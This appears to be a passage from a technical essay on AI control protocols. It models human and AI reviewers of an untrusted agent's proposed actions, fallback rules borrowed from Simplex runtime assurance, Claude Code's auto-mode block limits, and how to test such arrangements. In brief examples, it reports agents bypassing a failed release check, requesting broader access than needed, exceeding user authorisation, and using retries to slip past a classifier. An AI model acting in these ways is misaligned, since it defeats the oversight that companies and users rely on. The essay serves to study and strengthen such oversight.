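To see why a shift in the criterion matters, suppose that the reviewer's impressions of danger follow the same bell curves as the suspicion scores, with a mean of 0 for harmless proposals and 2 for harmful ones. The reviewer refuses a proposal when the impression exceeds a cut-off k. If p is the share of reviewed proposals that are harmful, the cut-off that leads to the fewest mistakes is

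k = 1 + ½ ln((1 − p) ÷ p).

| Harmful share of reviewed proposals | Cut-off k | Harmful proposals recognised | Harmless proposals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 22% | 1.63 | 64% | 5% |
| 2% | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 420 | 4.02 | 2% | under 0.01% |

The rows for 22% and 1 in 420 match what the company's reviewers would see at the two base rates in the earlier example. The reviewer's ability to tell harm from harmlessness is the same in every row. But when harm is rare, a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible will approve nearly everything and so miss most of the harm.

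A company should care more about a leaked database than about a needless refusal. If missing a harmful proposal is w times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the best cut-off falls by ½ ln w. With 2% of reviewed proposals harmful and w = 49, the cut-off returns to 1.00. The reviewer then recognises 84% of harmful proposals but refuses about 3 of every 20 harmless ones. Clear instructions about which mistake is worse might therefore raise accuracy, if reviewers act on them.

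They would not help a reviewer who can't tell harmful commands from harmless ones. Anthropic did not report how often its testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, roughly the rate among users in real work, then in this model the gap between their average impressions of harmful and harmless commands would be only 0.8 instead of 2. That would suggest the testers were barely reading the prompts. This is only a rough guide, because the 3% comes from different people in a different setting.

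Caruso and colleagues also found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the expectation that nothing will be. Reviewers of an agent's proposals rarely get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. Publication bias may also have inflated the average, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. All of these experiments used visual searches, which is a different task from reading commands or code.

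AI reviewers can also check less when the expected error rate is low. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a Claude model review short financial briefs written by an AI, with a tool for looking up the true figures. In 96% of reviews, the model looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. It switched from none to all at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. Checking only some of the figures would have been useful in this task, although the model lost little by not doing so. A company that uses a model as its reviewer should therefore test the model at the low rates of harm the company expects in practice.

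### Planting known cases

If people miss harm because they rarely see it, the company could show them harmful examples more often. Many airports do this with *threat image projection*, which adds stored pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats more frequent, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the user still catches them.

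In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among similar-looking Ls, with a T present in 10% of trials. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 real trials raised the share of real targets they found, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%.

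When all the planted cases contained one letter, people got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling the letter most common in the planted cases but did not inspect more items, which may explain why. If a company planted only destructive file deletions, its reviewers might get better at spotting deletions and still miss a leak.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a less encouraging result. Using simulated scans, they compared having two people read each image with having one person read it and spend the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with more realistic images, planting raised both correct detections and false alarms, but readers were about equally good at telling images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe concluded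 that planting targets did not merit a clinical trial.

Becker and colleagues compared planting cases with not planting any, while Chen and Howe compared it with adding a second reviewer. Planting could therefore be worthwhile for a company that has one reviewer per proposal, but no better than a second reviewer for a company that can afford one.

Planted cases also use up reviews. They were one trial in six in Becker and colleagues' first experiment. If 4 of the company's 20 daily reviews were planted, 16 would be left for real proposals, and the selection rate would fall from 48% to 44%. If accuracy rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, the catch rate would rise only from 32.5% to 33.5%. The better reason to plant cases may be that the company knows the right answers and can use them to measure accuracy. At 4 a day, it would have about 80 results after 20 working days, enough to roughly estimate each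 team's accuracy and notice a large drop.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching what the first one misses. In Anthropic's study, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught 6 of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People added so little mainly because they caught few commands overall. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and the two together would have reached 90.5%. The rest of the shortfall arose because the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the same pattern in breast screening, where tumours that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI.

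If two reviewers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful proposals, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two reviewers each miss half of harmful proposals, the share that both miss is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Together they miss a quarter of harmful proposals if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), and half if their errors are identical (ρ = 1), because the second reviewer then catches nothing that the first missed.

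Suppose the company can afford 40 reviews a day. It could have one person review each of 40 proposals, or two people review each of 20 and refuse any proposal that either of them rejects. If each reviewer recognises half of the harmful proposals, the catch rates are:

| Use of 40 reviews | Selection rate | Accuracy | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for each of 40 proposals | 60% | 50% | 30% |
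| Two reviewers for each of 20, independent errors | 48% | 75% | 36% |
| Two reviewers for each of 20, correlation 0.3 | 48% | 68% | 32% |
| Two reviewers for each of 20, correlation 0.75 | 48% | 56% | 27% |

A second opinion is the better use of the extra reviews if the correlation is below about 0.5. It would also cause more mistaken refusals per proposal, because either reviewer can reject a proposal.

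The correlations of 0.3 and 0.75 are close to those in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), in which people and four AI models tried to identify synthetic images of legal evidence. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between them, but the correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. If reviews of agents' actions behave similarly, a person and a model would make a better pair than two models, provided the person is paying attention.

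*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the problem is worst when the reviewing model comes from the same family as the agent. The two share much of their training, and a reviewer that sees only the finished code, without a written specification, has nothing separate to check it against. The argument is based on the theory of combining classifiers, not on measurements, but it is a good reason to choose a reviewer from a different developer when the agent is untrusted.

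Evidence on whether pairing two people helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. According to Chen and Howe, the paired searchers in the latter study tended to miss the same targets.

### When reviewers disagree about what is harmful

Reviewers' accuracy can be measured only after someone has decided which proposals are harmful. Researchers often measure agreement on such labels with *kappa*, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In Yan's study, three people labelled 120 agent tools by what the tools do. Their kappa was 0.89 both for whether a tool handles sensitive data and for whether it affects anyone besides the user.

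Reviewers may agree less about what is too risky. Turan had a language model judge 125 agent actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The kappa among the three roles was 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Because Turan wrote the roles to differ, the kappa is weak evidence of how much real reviewers would disagree, but it shows how much a result can depend on the reviewer's tolerance for risk.

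If the company's two reviewers differ this much, whether a proposal is approved depends on who is working. Adding a third reviewer would settle individual cases but wouldn't clarify what the company wants. A written rule such as "Refuse any upload of customer data to an outside site" could help more, because reviewers would apply it by judging what an action does, and the people in Yan's study could mostly agree on that.

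### How many reviews one person can do

Turan also models a reviewer who tires. If ℓ is the number of reviews the person has done and C is their capacity, the chance that they recognise a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25 reviews. Accuracy then drops by 2 percentage points per review, to 80% at the 35th and 50% at the 50th, and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

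Turan applied this to the 125 actions, about two-thirds of which count as dangerous. Sending too few to review lets dangerous actions run unchecked, while sending too many tires the reviewer. The best of the thresholds tested sends a little under two-thirds or three-quarters of actions to review, depending on capacity:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to review |
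|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, reviewing all 125 actions lets through 57% of the dangerous ones, while reviewing only the 80 with the highest scores (64%) lets through 42%. By the formula, the reviewer's average accuracy is about 48% over 125 reviews and 65% over 80. The extra 45 reviews cover the lowest-scoring actions, but the early ones leave the reviewer more tired when dangerous actions arrive later.

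Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data. Anthropic's testers did worse after many prompts, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. The model would also predict perfect accuracy at 20 reviews a day, which no study of people supports. And because the set contains so many dangerous actions, the best share to review is a poor guide for a company where 1% of proposals are harmful.

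The order of reviews matters as much as their number. If the reviewer checked the 125 actions from the highest score to the lowest, the top 80 would get the same attention as before, and the other 45 reviews could increase the number caught but not reduce it. Auditors can work in this order, but people who approve actions as they arrive can't, so limiting the number of reviews per person matters more for approvals than for audits.

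## What should replace a refused action?

When a reviewer refuses a proposed action, the agent's task is still unfinished. The company can skip the step, ask the agent for another approach, give the step to a person or a simpler trusted system, or stop the whole task.

| Replacement | Cost in usefulness | Delay | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The value of the step and of any later steps that need it | None | Harm from leaving the step undone |
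| Ask the agent again | Small if a safer route exists | Seconds or minutes | The new proposal may also be harmful |
| Pass it to a person | The person's time | Minutes to a day | The person's own mistakes |
| Use a simpler trusted system | Whatever the system can't do | Usually short | A step that the system can't finish |
| Stop the task | All the unfinished work | Until someone restarts it | Half-finished changes |

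Doing nothing in place of a refused action is fine if the action was tidying a code comment, but not if it was renewing a security certificate that expires tonight.

Asking the agent for another action often works because the refused one requested more than the task needed. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control when a narrower role would have been enough. But an agent may also try to bypass whatever blocked it. In another case from Anthropic, a software release failed a check, and the agent tried again with the check switched off.

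A retry also gives a harmful proposal a second chance. If 48% of harmful proposals are selected for review and reviewers catch half of those, 76% get through. If the agent may try once more after each refusal, and the protocol treats the new version like any other proposal, the share rises to 94%. Sending every retry to a reviewer reduces it to 88%. Giving the refused step to a trusted system instead keeps it at 76%, if that system can do the work.

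### What a mistaken refusal costs

The choice of replacement also affects how readily the company should refuse. Suppose a proposal has probability p of causing harm H, and refusing it when it is harmless costs c. Refusing is better than letting it run when pH > (1 − p)c, which means when

p > c ÷ (H + c).

If a harmful action does 100 units of damage, and mistakenly refusing a harmless one does 1 unit because the agent quickly finds another route, the company should refuse any proposal with more than about a 1% chance of harm. The limit is 4.8% if the refusal loses the step and does 5 units of damage, and 33% if it stops the whole task and does 50. The company can therefore refuse much less suspicious proposals when a mistaken refusal disrupts little work. These limits assume that the replacement action itself can't cause harm. If half of the harmful proposals come back in a form that gets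 through, the limit when the agent retries rises from 1% to 2%.

Stopping the task is especially wasteful when tasks are long. In Anthropic's test, 0.4% of harmless actions were mistakenly blocked. If every such block ended the task and the mistakes were independent, 33% of tasks with 100 harmless actions would end early, and 87% of those with 500. Anthropic instead lets Claude continue, so Claude usually needs only one retry after a mistaken block.

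### The Simplex architecture

Engineers who build aircraft and cars have a well-developed method, called *runtime assurance*, for using a simple trusted system as a backup. It checks an unverified controller's commands while the system is running and replaces any that would be unsafe. One well-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

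The system has a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct, but not a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list but not change any items, then check that the result is in order. If it is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

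It is hard to check whether a flight command is correct, so Sha proposes checking whether the backup controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the command runs. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated main controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's control laws. The main controller should keep the plane within the limits that the simpler one can handle.

The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

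Suppose a car is travelling towards a wall at 30 metres per second, and its backup controller can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. The switching point follows in three steps:

1. The stopping distance is speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 900 ÷ 16 ≈ 56 metres.
2. If the switch waits until the car is 50 metres away, the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second despite full braking.
3. If the switch checks only every half second, the car can travel another 15 metres before the next check. The switch must therefore brake at the first check that finds the car within about 71 metres of the wall.

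*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's seminar slides on Sha's paper of the same title, defines the *recovery region* as the states from which the backup can recover. The switch has to act when the car reaches the edge of this region, well before it reaches the wall.

Switching too early also has a downside. Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighter jets, levels the wings and pulls up when the plane is about to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots since 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13. Yet its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, according to Hobbs and colleagues. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Claude Code users do something similar when they bypass its permission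 prompts.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) compares several replacements in simulations of a self-driving car whose machine-learning system failed to notice an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a backup. With a backup that could only brake, it never crashed but never finished the route, partly because the researchers ended each run once the car stopped.

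When the obstacle was in the next lane and braking was unnecessary, the car without a backup finished all ten runs, but with the braking backup it finished only one. A version that used lane information to choose between braking and easing off the accelerator finished seven, still without a crash.

Bansal and colleagues also tested having the main system try again. The safety system sends the planner the constraint its plan violates, checks the new plan, and brakes if that plan is unsafe too. In a different simulator, the car finished 29 of 39 runs this way, but the result depended on the planner starting to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. A retry therefore preserves more usefulness than an immediate stop, as long as the backup still has time to act if the retry fails.

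### Does the analogy hold for a software agent?

Some of the work on backup controllers also applies to untrusted agents. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so in principle it also covers a hostile one. Sha requires that faults in the complex part of the system can't corrupt the backup. For an agent, this means denying it permission to change the recovery tools and saved data.

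The main difficulty is that the backup needs a safe state to aim for. Bansal and colleagues assume that the car starts in a state where a safe action exists, and that this action always leads to another such state. A car can stop, and a plane can circle. Suppose, though, that an agent is moving customer addresses to a new database table in four steps:

1. Create the new table.
2. Copy the addresses into it.
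3. Switch the company's servers over to the new table.
4. Delete the old table.

If a reviewer refuses a command halfway through step 3, some servers will be saving changes in the old table and others in the new one. Stopping there would let the tables diverge further. Restoring the copy from before the migration would lose every change customers have made since. A weaker trusted model might not know how to merge the tables and finish the migration.

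The backup may not need to finish the task, however. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller in a Simplex system only has to maintain or recover safety, not do everything the advanced controller can. For example, a short script could stop customers from changing their addresses until a person has merged the tables. This is tolerable, though it inconveniences customers while it lasts.

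The company can also plan the migration so that the backup can always recover. If every server saves each change to both tables during step 3, the company can return to the old table at any time before step 4. Deleting the old table then corresponds to the wall, so the company should require approval just before that command. Reviewing it carefully could help more than skimming every command in the migration.

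Finding the recovery region is harder for software than for a car. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that the safety of a switching rule depends on how accurately engineers describe the region from which the backup can recover. For the car, they can calculate that region from physics. Foo mentions that engineers may have to find it by experiment in chemical plants, where they often have no precise model. A company could similarly test the recovery on a copy of its database.

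The analogy works better in domains that already have verified programs. *GURU* (2026) applies Simplex to a hierarchy of AI agents in engineering. Validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms form the trusted tier, and a rules engine serves as the switch.

**Undoing a task in steps.** *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that database engineers often use *sagas*, which split a long operation into small transactions and pair each with another that reverses its effects. If the task fails, the system reverses the completed transactions, starting with the most recent. *RAC* criticises an existing saga system for agents for relying on prompts to a language model, which can lead to invented steps. If the agent is untrusted, the company has another reason not to let it write its own recovery plan unchecked. *POLAR* (2026) derives the recovery steps from a formal description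 of the available actions and shows them before approval, so a reviewer can check both the action and how it would be undone.

Sagas can't reverse actions like the log upload. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for such actions, and warns that reversing one agent's changes may require coordination with other agents working at the same time.

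*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a system can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the outside world. If the agent goes back to a point before it made a payment, it may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a security study that demonstrated such double payments, and concludes that none of the recovery systems it compares removes the need to sort out effects that have already reached outside services. Rollback mechanisms also seem to be uncommon. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of 435 works.

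### Claude Code's fallback rule

Claude Code's auto mode has Claude try a different action first and asks the user only after repeated blocks. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Users can't change either limit.

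Engineers would call this pause a *latched* switch, which Hobbs and colleagues define as one that stays on the backup until a separate release condition is met. Here that condition is a single approval, which is a weak safeguard against an untrusted agent because people rarely refuse dangerous commands at such prompts.

Three mistaken blocks in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence. If the classifier mistakenly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, it would block three given harmless actions in a row about once in 16 million times. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's infrastructure, which would make it misjudge many similar actions. At the same 0.4% rate, independent mistakes would add up to 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions on average.

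The limits also restrict how many times an agent can retry a blocked action. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. If each new attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success after a first block would be 31% with two more attempts and 97% with nineteen. The real figures are probably lower because the classifier is likely to judge similar attempts in the same way, but the calculation is still a reason to set a low limit for actions that could do serious damage.

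Anthropic originally designed Claude Code to end a run at either limit if nobody was available to answer prompts. Now Claude Code skips the blocked action and lets Claude continue. This saves more useful work, but a company that distrusts its agent might prefer the original design if stopping halfway is safe.

Anthropic's auto mode blocks production migrations by default. A user can approve one by naming the specific action, and the approval doesn't extend to later migrations unless the user says so. For high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

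### Replacements that use up reviews

A refusal can create more work for the reviewers who made it. Suppose the company has enough staff time for 20 fifteen-minute reviews a day, and reviewers refuse one in five of the proposals they review. If each refusal takes as much additional time as e reviews, they can review 20 ÷ (1 + 0.2e) original proposals a day. The table uses the earlier bell curves and assumes harmful proposals are too rare to affect the threshold.

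| What follows a refusal | Extra reviews' worth of time | Original proposals reviewed a day | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20 | 48% |
| One new proposal, which staff review | 1 | 16.7 | 45% |
| Three smaller steps, which staff review | 3 | 12.5 | 40% |
| A person does the step in an hour | 4 | 11.1 | 39% |

Sending every sensitive action to a person would use up the budget much faster. Vorwerck reports that, before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a tool that approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent the rest to a person. With 1,000 proposals a day, such a tool would send about 100 for review, five times the company's budget of 20. At Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. If the company ran 100 sessions a day with the same block rate and sent every block to a person, it would use at least 10 of its 20 reviews.

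A company can save reviews by preparing automatic replacements for commonly refused actions, such as storing a file on an internal drive instead of uploading it. It can also let the agent retry routine steps under an automated check, and involve a person only after the check has blocked the agent repeatedly. It should limit the number of refusals per task, because one agent that keeps making bad proposals could otherwise use up the reviews meant for the others.

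## What should a test of the arrangement measure?

A limit on refusals, like the earlier rules, affects both how much harm gets through and how much work the agent finishes. A control evaluation should therefore test the whole arrangement: the agent, its tools, the scoring program, the reviewer, the replacement rule and the review budget. Changing any one can change the result. For example, allowing retries after a refusal lets more harm through even if the agent, scores and reviewers stay the same.

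*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording the version of every part of the system, including prompts, tool definitions, retry policy and the program that checks the results. A result labelled only with a model's name leaves out most of what teams change between releases. For a review arrangement, the record should also include how many cases each reviewer handled and how long they took. Reporting selection rate and reviewer accuracy separately helps explain a low catch rate.

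### Harm and useful work at each budget

The test should measure both the harm that gets through and the useful work that gets done, because a protocol that refuses every action lets no harm through but finishes no tasks. Harm is the total damage from harmful actions that run, minus whatever an audit undoes in time. Useful work is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent finishes correctly.

The same kind of check can increase useful work in one setting and reduce it in another. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into a gate, a program that allows or blocks each tool call. In an airline booking test, the gate helped the agent complete more tasks. It blocked forbidden cancellations that would have left the database in the wrong state, which made the agent find another plan. In another set of tests, where legitimate work could look exactly like an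 attack, the gate reduced useful work by up to 76 percentage points.

Both outcomes also depend on the budget. The next table uses invented figures. Each day the agent works on 100 tasks and makes 1,000 proposals, 40 of which would send something outside the company. Ten of the 1,000 proposals are harmful, and five of those ten are outgoing. The other 35 outgoing proposals are harmless, and each is the last step of a different task. The reviewer recognises half of the harmful proposals and never refuses a harmless one.

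Under the "top scores" protocol, staff review the highest-scoring proposals of any kind, and everything else runs. The scores follow the earlier bell curves. Under the "hold" protocol, staff review only outgoing proposals, in random order, and any they don't reach never run.

| Reviews a day | Harmful actions that run (top scores) | Harmful actions that run (hold) | Tasks finished (top scores) | Tasks finished (hold) |
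|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100 | 65 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 5.6 | 100 | 74 |
| 20 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 100 | 83 |
| 40 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 100 | 100 |

The hold protocol lets through less harm at 20 reviews a day, but more above about 36 because staff never look at internal proposals. A test at 20 reviews alone would therefore mislead a company about to hire a second reviewer.

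Under the hold protocol, extra reviews increase harm because each one can release a proposal that would otherwise never have run, and the reviewer misses half of the harmful proposals. Extra reviews also allow more tasks to be finished, but a graph of harm alone would omit this benefit and make reviewing look counterproductive.

At 20 reviews, neither protocol is better on both outcomes. Holding prevents about 1.5 more harmful actions a day but leaves 17 tasks unfinished, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful action is at least as bad as about 11 unfinished tasks. At 40 reviews, the company doesn't face this tradeoff, because both protocols finish every task and the top-scores protocol lets through less harm. The company can also read the value of more staff from the curve. Under the top-scores protocol, going from 20 reviews to 40 prevents about 0.7 more harmful actions a day, and preventing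 roughly another 0.7 takes 40 more reviews.

Counting finished tasks is closer to what the company wants from the agent than counting allowed actions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) measures the loss of usefulness as the share of legitimate actions that a gate blocks or changes. By that measure, the hold protocol at 20 reviews loses less than 2%. Yet it leaves 17% of tasks unfinished, because the actions it holds are the ones that complete them.

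### Decisions to make before the first run

The company should write down the range of budgets, the harm scale and the rule for choosing a protocol before it sees any results. Otherwise it could pick whichever budget or scale favours the protocol it already prefers. On the harm scale, for example, a leaked customer database might count as 1,000 and a spoiled test file as 1. The budget should be in staff hours and include the reviews that follow a refusal, so that the extra reviewing for a protocol with many retries is counted.

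Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a rule in *AGENT-RISK*. They tested changes to the gate on an agent that runs commands on a computer, and counted any executed violation of a stated policy as harm. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could be confident that at most 25% of task attempts would involve harm and at least 37% would succeed. These limits suited their test environment, where the agent caused harm in about a third of attempts without a gate, but would be far too loose for most companies.

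Published guidance on testing agents is still at an early stage. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed 52 studies of recommended practice for AI evaluation but left out agent testing, for which separate practices had only recently begun to emerge. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued two drafts for comment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) covers automated tests of language models and agent systems. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's goals.

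*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most detailed advice on procedure. It does not cover agent evaluations but says that many of the same practices apply to them. It recommends agreeing on the objectives and methods before collecting data (*preregistration*) and making test conditions resemble real use as far as is practical.

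### Choosing and weighting the test cases

The company needs separate cases for setting the threshold and for measuring the result. If it tries 30 thresholds on one set of cases and reports the best, part of that threshold's apparent advantage will be luck. The International Network says that using the same cases for both is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests a handful of cases for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. A company with thousands of recorded proposals could tune on a smaller share, since the number of cases in each set is what matters.

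*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a random split can put related cases in both the tuning set and the final test set. If copying a database is in the tuning set and uploading that copy is in the final set, the upload is no longer a fresh case. All the steps of one task, and any reworded versions of it, should stay in the same set.

The test should include ordinary proposals, unusual but harmless ones, and harmful ones, because unusual work can take up most of the reviews. With a base rate of 1%, a random sample of 600 real proposals would contain only about six harmful ones. The usual solution is to include many more of the rare kinds than occur in practice, then *reweight* the results by multiplying each kind's result by how often the company expects that kind to occur.

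The table shows how much this can matter. It uses the earlier bell curves, a threshold of 2.05 and 200 test cases of each kind.

| Kind of proposal | Share above threshold | Sent to review in the test | Expected number a day | Sent to review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, harmless | 2% | 4 of 200 | 940 | 19 |
| Unusual, harmless | 83% | 166 of 200 | 50 | 41 |
| Harmful | 48% | 96 of 200 | 10 | 5 |
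| All | | 266 of 600 | 1,000 | 65 |

In the test, 36% of the proposals sent to review are harmful, but in real use only about 7% would be, and this lower rate could make reviewers less accurate. Staff would also receive 65 proposals a day at this threshold, when they can review only 20. The company should therefore reweight the tuning cases before it sets the threshold, and also reweight the final results.

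Choosing weights for different kinds of harmful proposals is harder. A company can count how often its agents do database maintenance, but it has no such count for sabotage, and a hostile agent could choose whichever kind the protocol catches least often. The International Network advises using averages to describe typical performance and worst-case figures to assess risk. Here, that means weighting the harmless kinds by their expected frequency and reporting each harmful kind separately. If the protocol catches 60% of file deletions and 5% of slow leaks, the risk assessment would use the 5% figure rather than the 32.5% average.

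### What to compare the protocol with

A catch rate is hard to interpret alone, so the test should include simpler arrangements on the same cases. With ten harmful proposals a day and reviewers who recognise half of those they see, the results for the example are:

- **No review:** all 10 harmful actions run.
- **20 random reviews:** 9.9 run.
- **20 reviews of the highest scores:** 7.8 run.
- **Full review:** 5 run.

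Random review shows what the staff's time achieves without any scoring. If a protocol does no better than random review, its scores add nothing. Full review shows how much of the remaining harm the company could prevent by choosing proposals better. Perfect selection with the same reviewers would reduce the 7.8 to 5, and only better reviewers could reduce it further.

Full review would take far more hours than the staff have, so the company would have to estimate how well full review works from a sample. It should spread that sample over many sittings, so that reviewers' tiredness doesn't make full review look worse than it is.

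The measure of useful work also needs a baseline. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in a widely used test, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Those tasks were impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to change, and the test counted an unchanged database as success. In a control evaluation with the same flaw, a protocol that blocked every action would appear perfectly safe and fairly useful. Running a do-nothing agent through the test is an easy way to check for this flaw.

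Baselines go out of date as tools and test environments change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends rerunning at least a sample of the old arrangement alongside the new one. If the old arrangement now does worse too, the test has probably changed.

### Replaying recordings or running the agent live

The easiest test to run is a *replay*. The company records a few weeks of proposals with their scores and outcomes, then works out what each protocol would have done with them. It can compare dozens of thresholds and budgets this way without running the agent again. The comparison is also paired, meaning every protocol handles the same proposals, so none benefits from an easier week.

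The difficulty is that a refusal changes what happens next. Zhao and colleagues compare each recorded attempt at a task with what a new gate would have done, and sort the attempts into three groups:

1. If the new gate would have allowed every action, the recording already shows the result.
2. If it would have stopped the task, the recording shows everything up to that point, and the company decides what an unfinished task costs.
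3. If it would have refused an action and let the agent try something else, the recording can't show what the agent would have tried.

Even the second group depends on what the company recorded. Suppose a gate would have stopped a task at its third step, and the recording shows only that harm occurred at some point. The gate would have prevented harm at the fourth step but not at the first. In one test, Zhao and colleagues could show that harm would be at most 6.4% when the recording included the step at which harm occurred, but only that it would be at most 15.9% when it didn't.

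For the third group, they saved the state of the test computer before each suspicious action so that they could restore it, refuse the action and let the agent continue. They tried this on two gates, using 7,200 recorded attempts in which every action had run. Gate 1 would have refused at least one action in 14% of attempts, and gate 2 in 41%. The table shows each method's estimate of the share of attempts with harm.

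| Method | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Treat each refusal as the end of the task | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Skip refused actions and continue the recording | 31.1% | 19.0% |
| Rerun from the saved state after a refusal | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Treating a refusal as the end of the task made both gates look safer than they were, because it left out the harm the agent did after trying again. It would have led to approving gate 1, whose harm exceeded the 25% limit in the live runs. The recording alone could only narrow gate 2's harm to between 10.0% and 45.1%. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live runs for both gates, with 15% as many calls to the agent, not counting the original recording. They needed half as many calls as the smallest live test that would usually have settled both decisions.

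These agents were not trying to evade the gate and ran on fairly small models, so the result supports the method more than it supports any figure for a hostile agent. Ray gives a general reason to expect the problem with any agent. If blocking an action can change what the agent proposes later, scores and recordings from runs without blocking are not enough to determine the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

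*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses a similar method to find the causes of agents' failures. It restores a recorded state, substitutes a different action and lets the agent finish. It also repeats the original action from the same state and lets the agent finish, because an agent may act differently the second time even if nothing has changed. Comparing the new run with the old recording could make this variation look like an effect of the substituted action.

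The gates tested by Zhao and colleagues could refuse any number of actions, but a limited review budget makes tasks compete for reviews. If an agent resubmits a refused upload in a new form and uses another of the day's 20 reviews, a proposal from a different task may go unreviewed. Rerunning each refused task separately would miss this effect, so the company would have to rerun the rest of the working day with all the tasks sharing the same 20 reviews.

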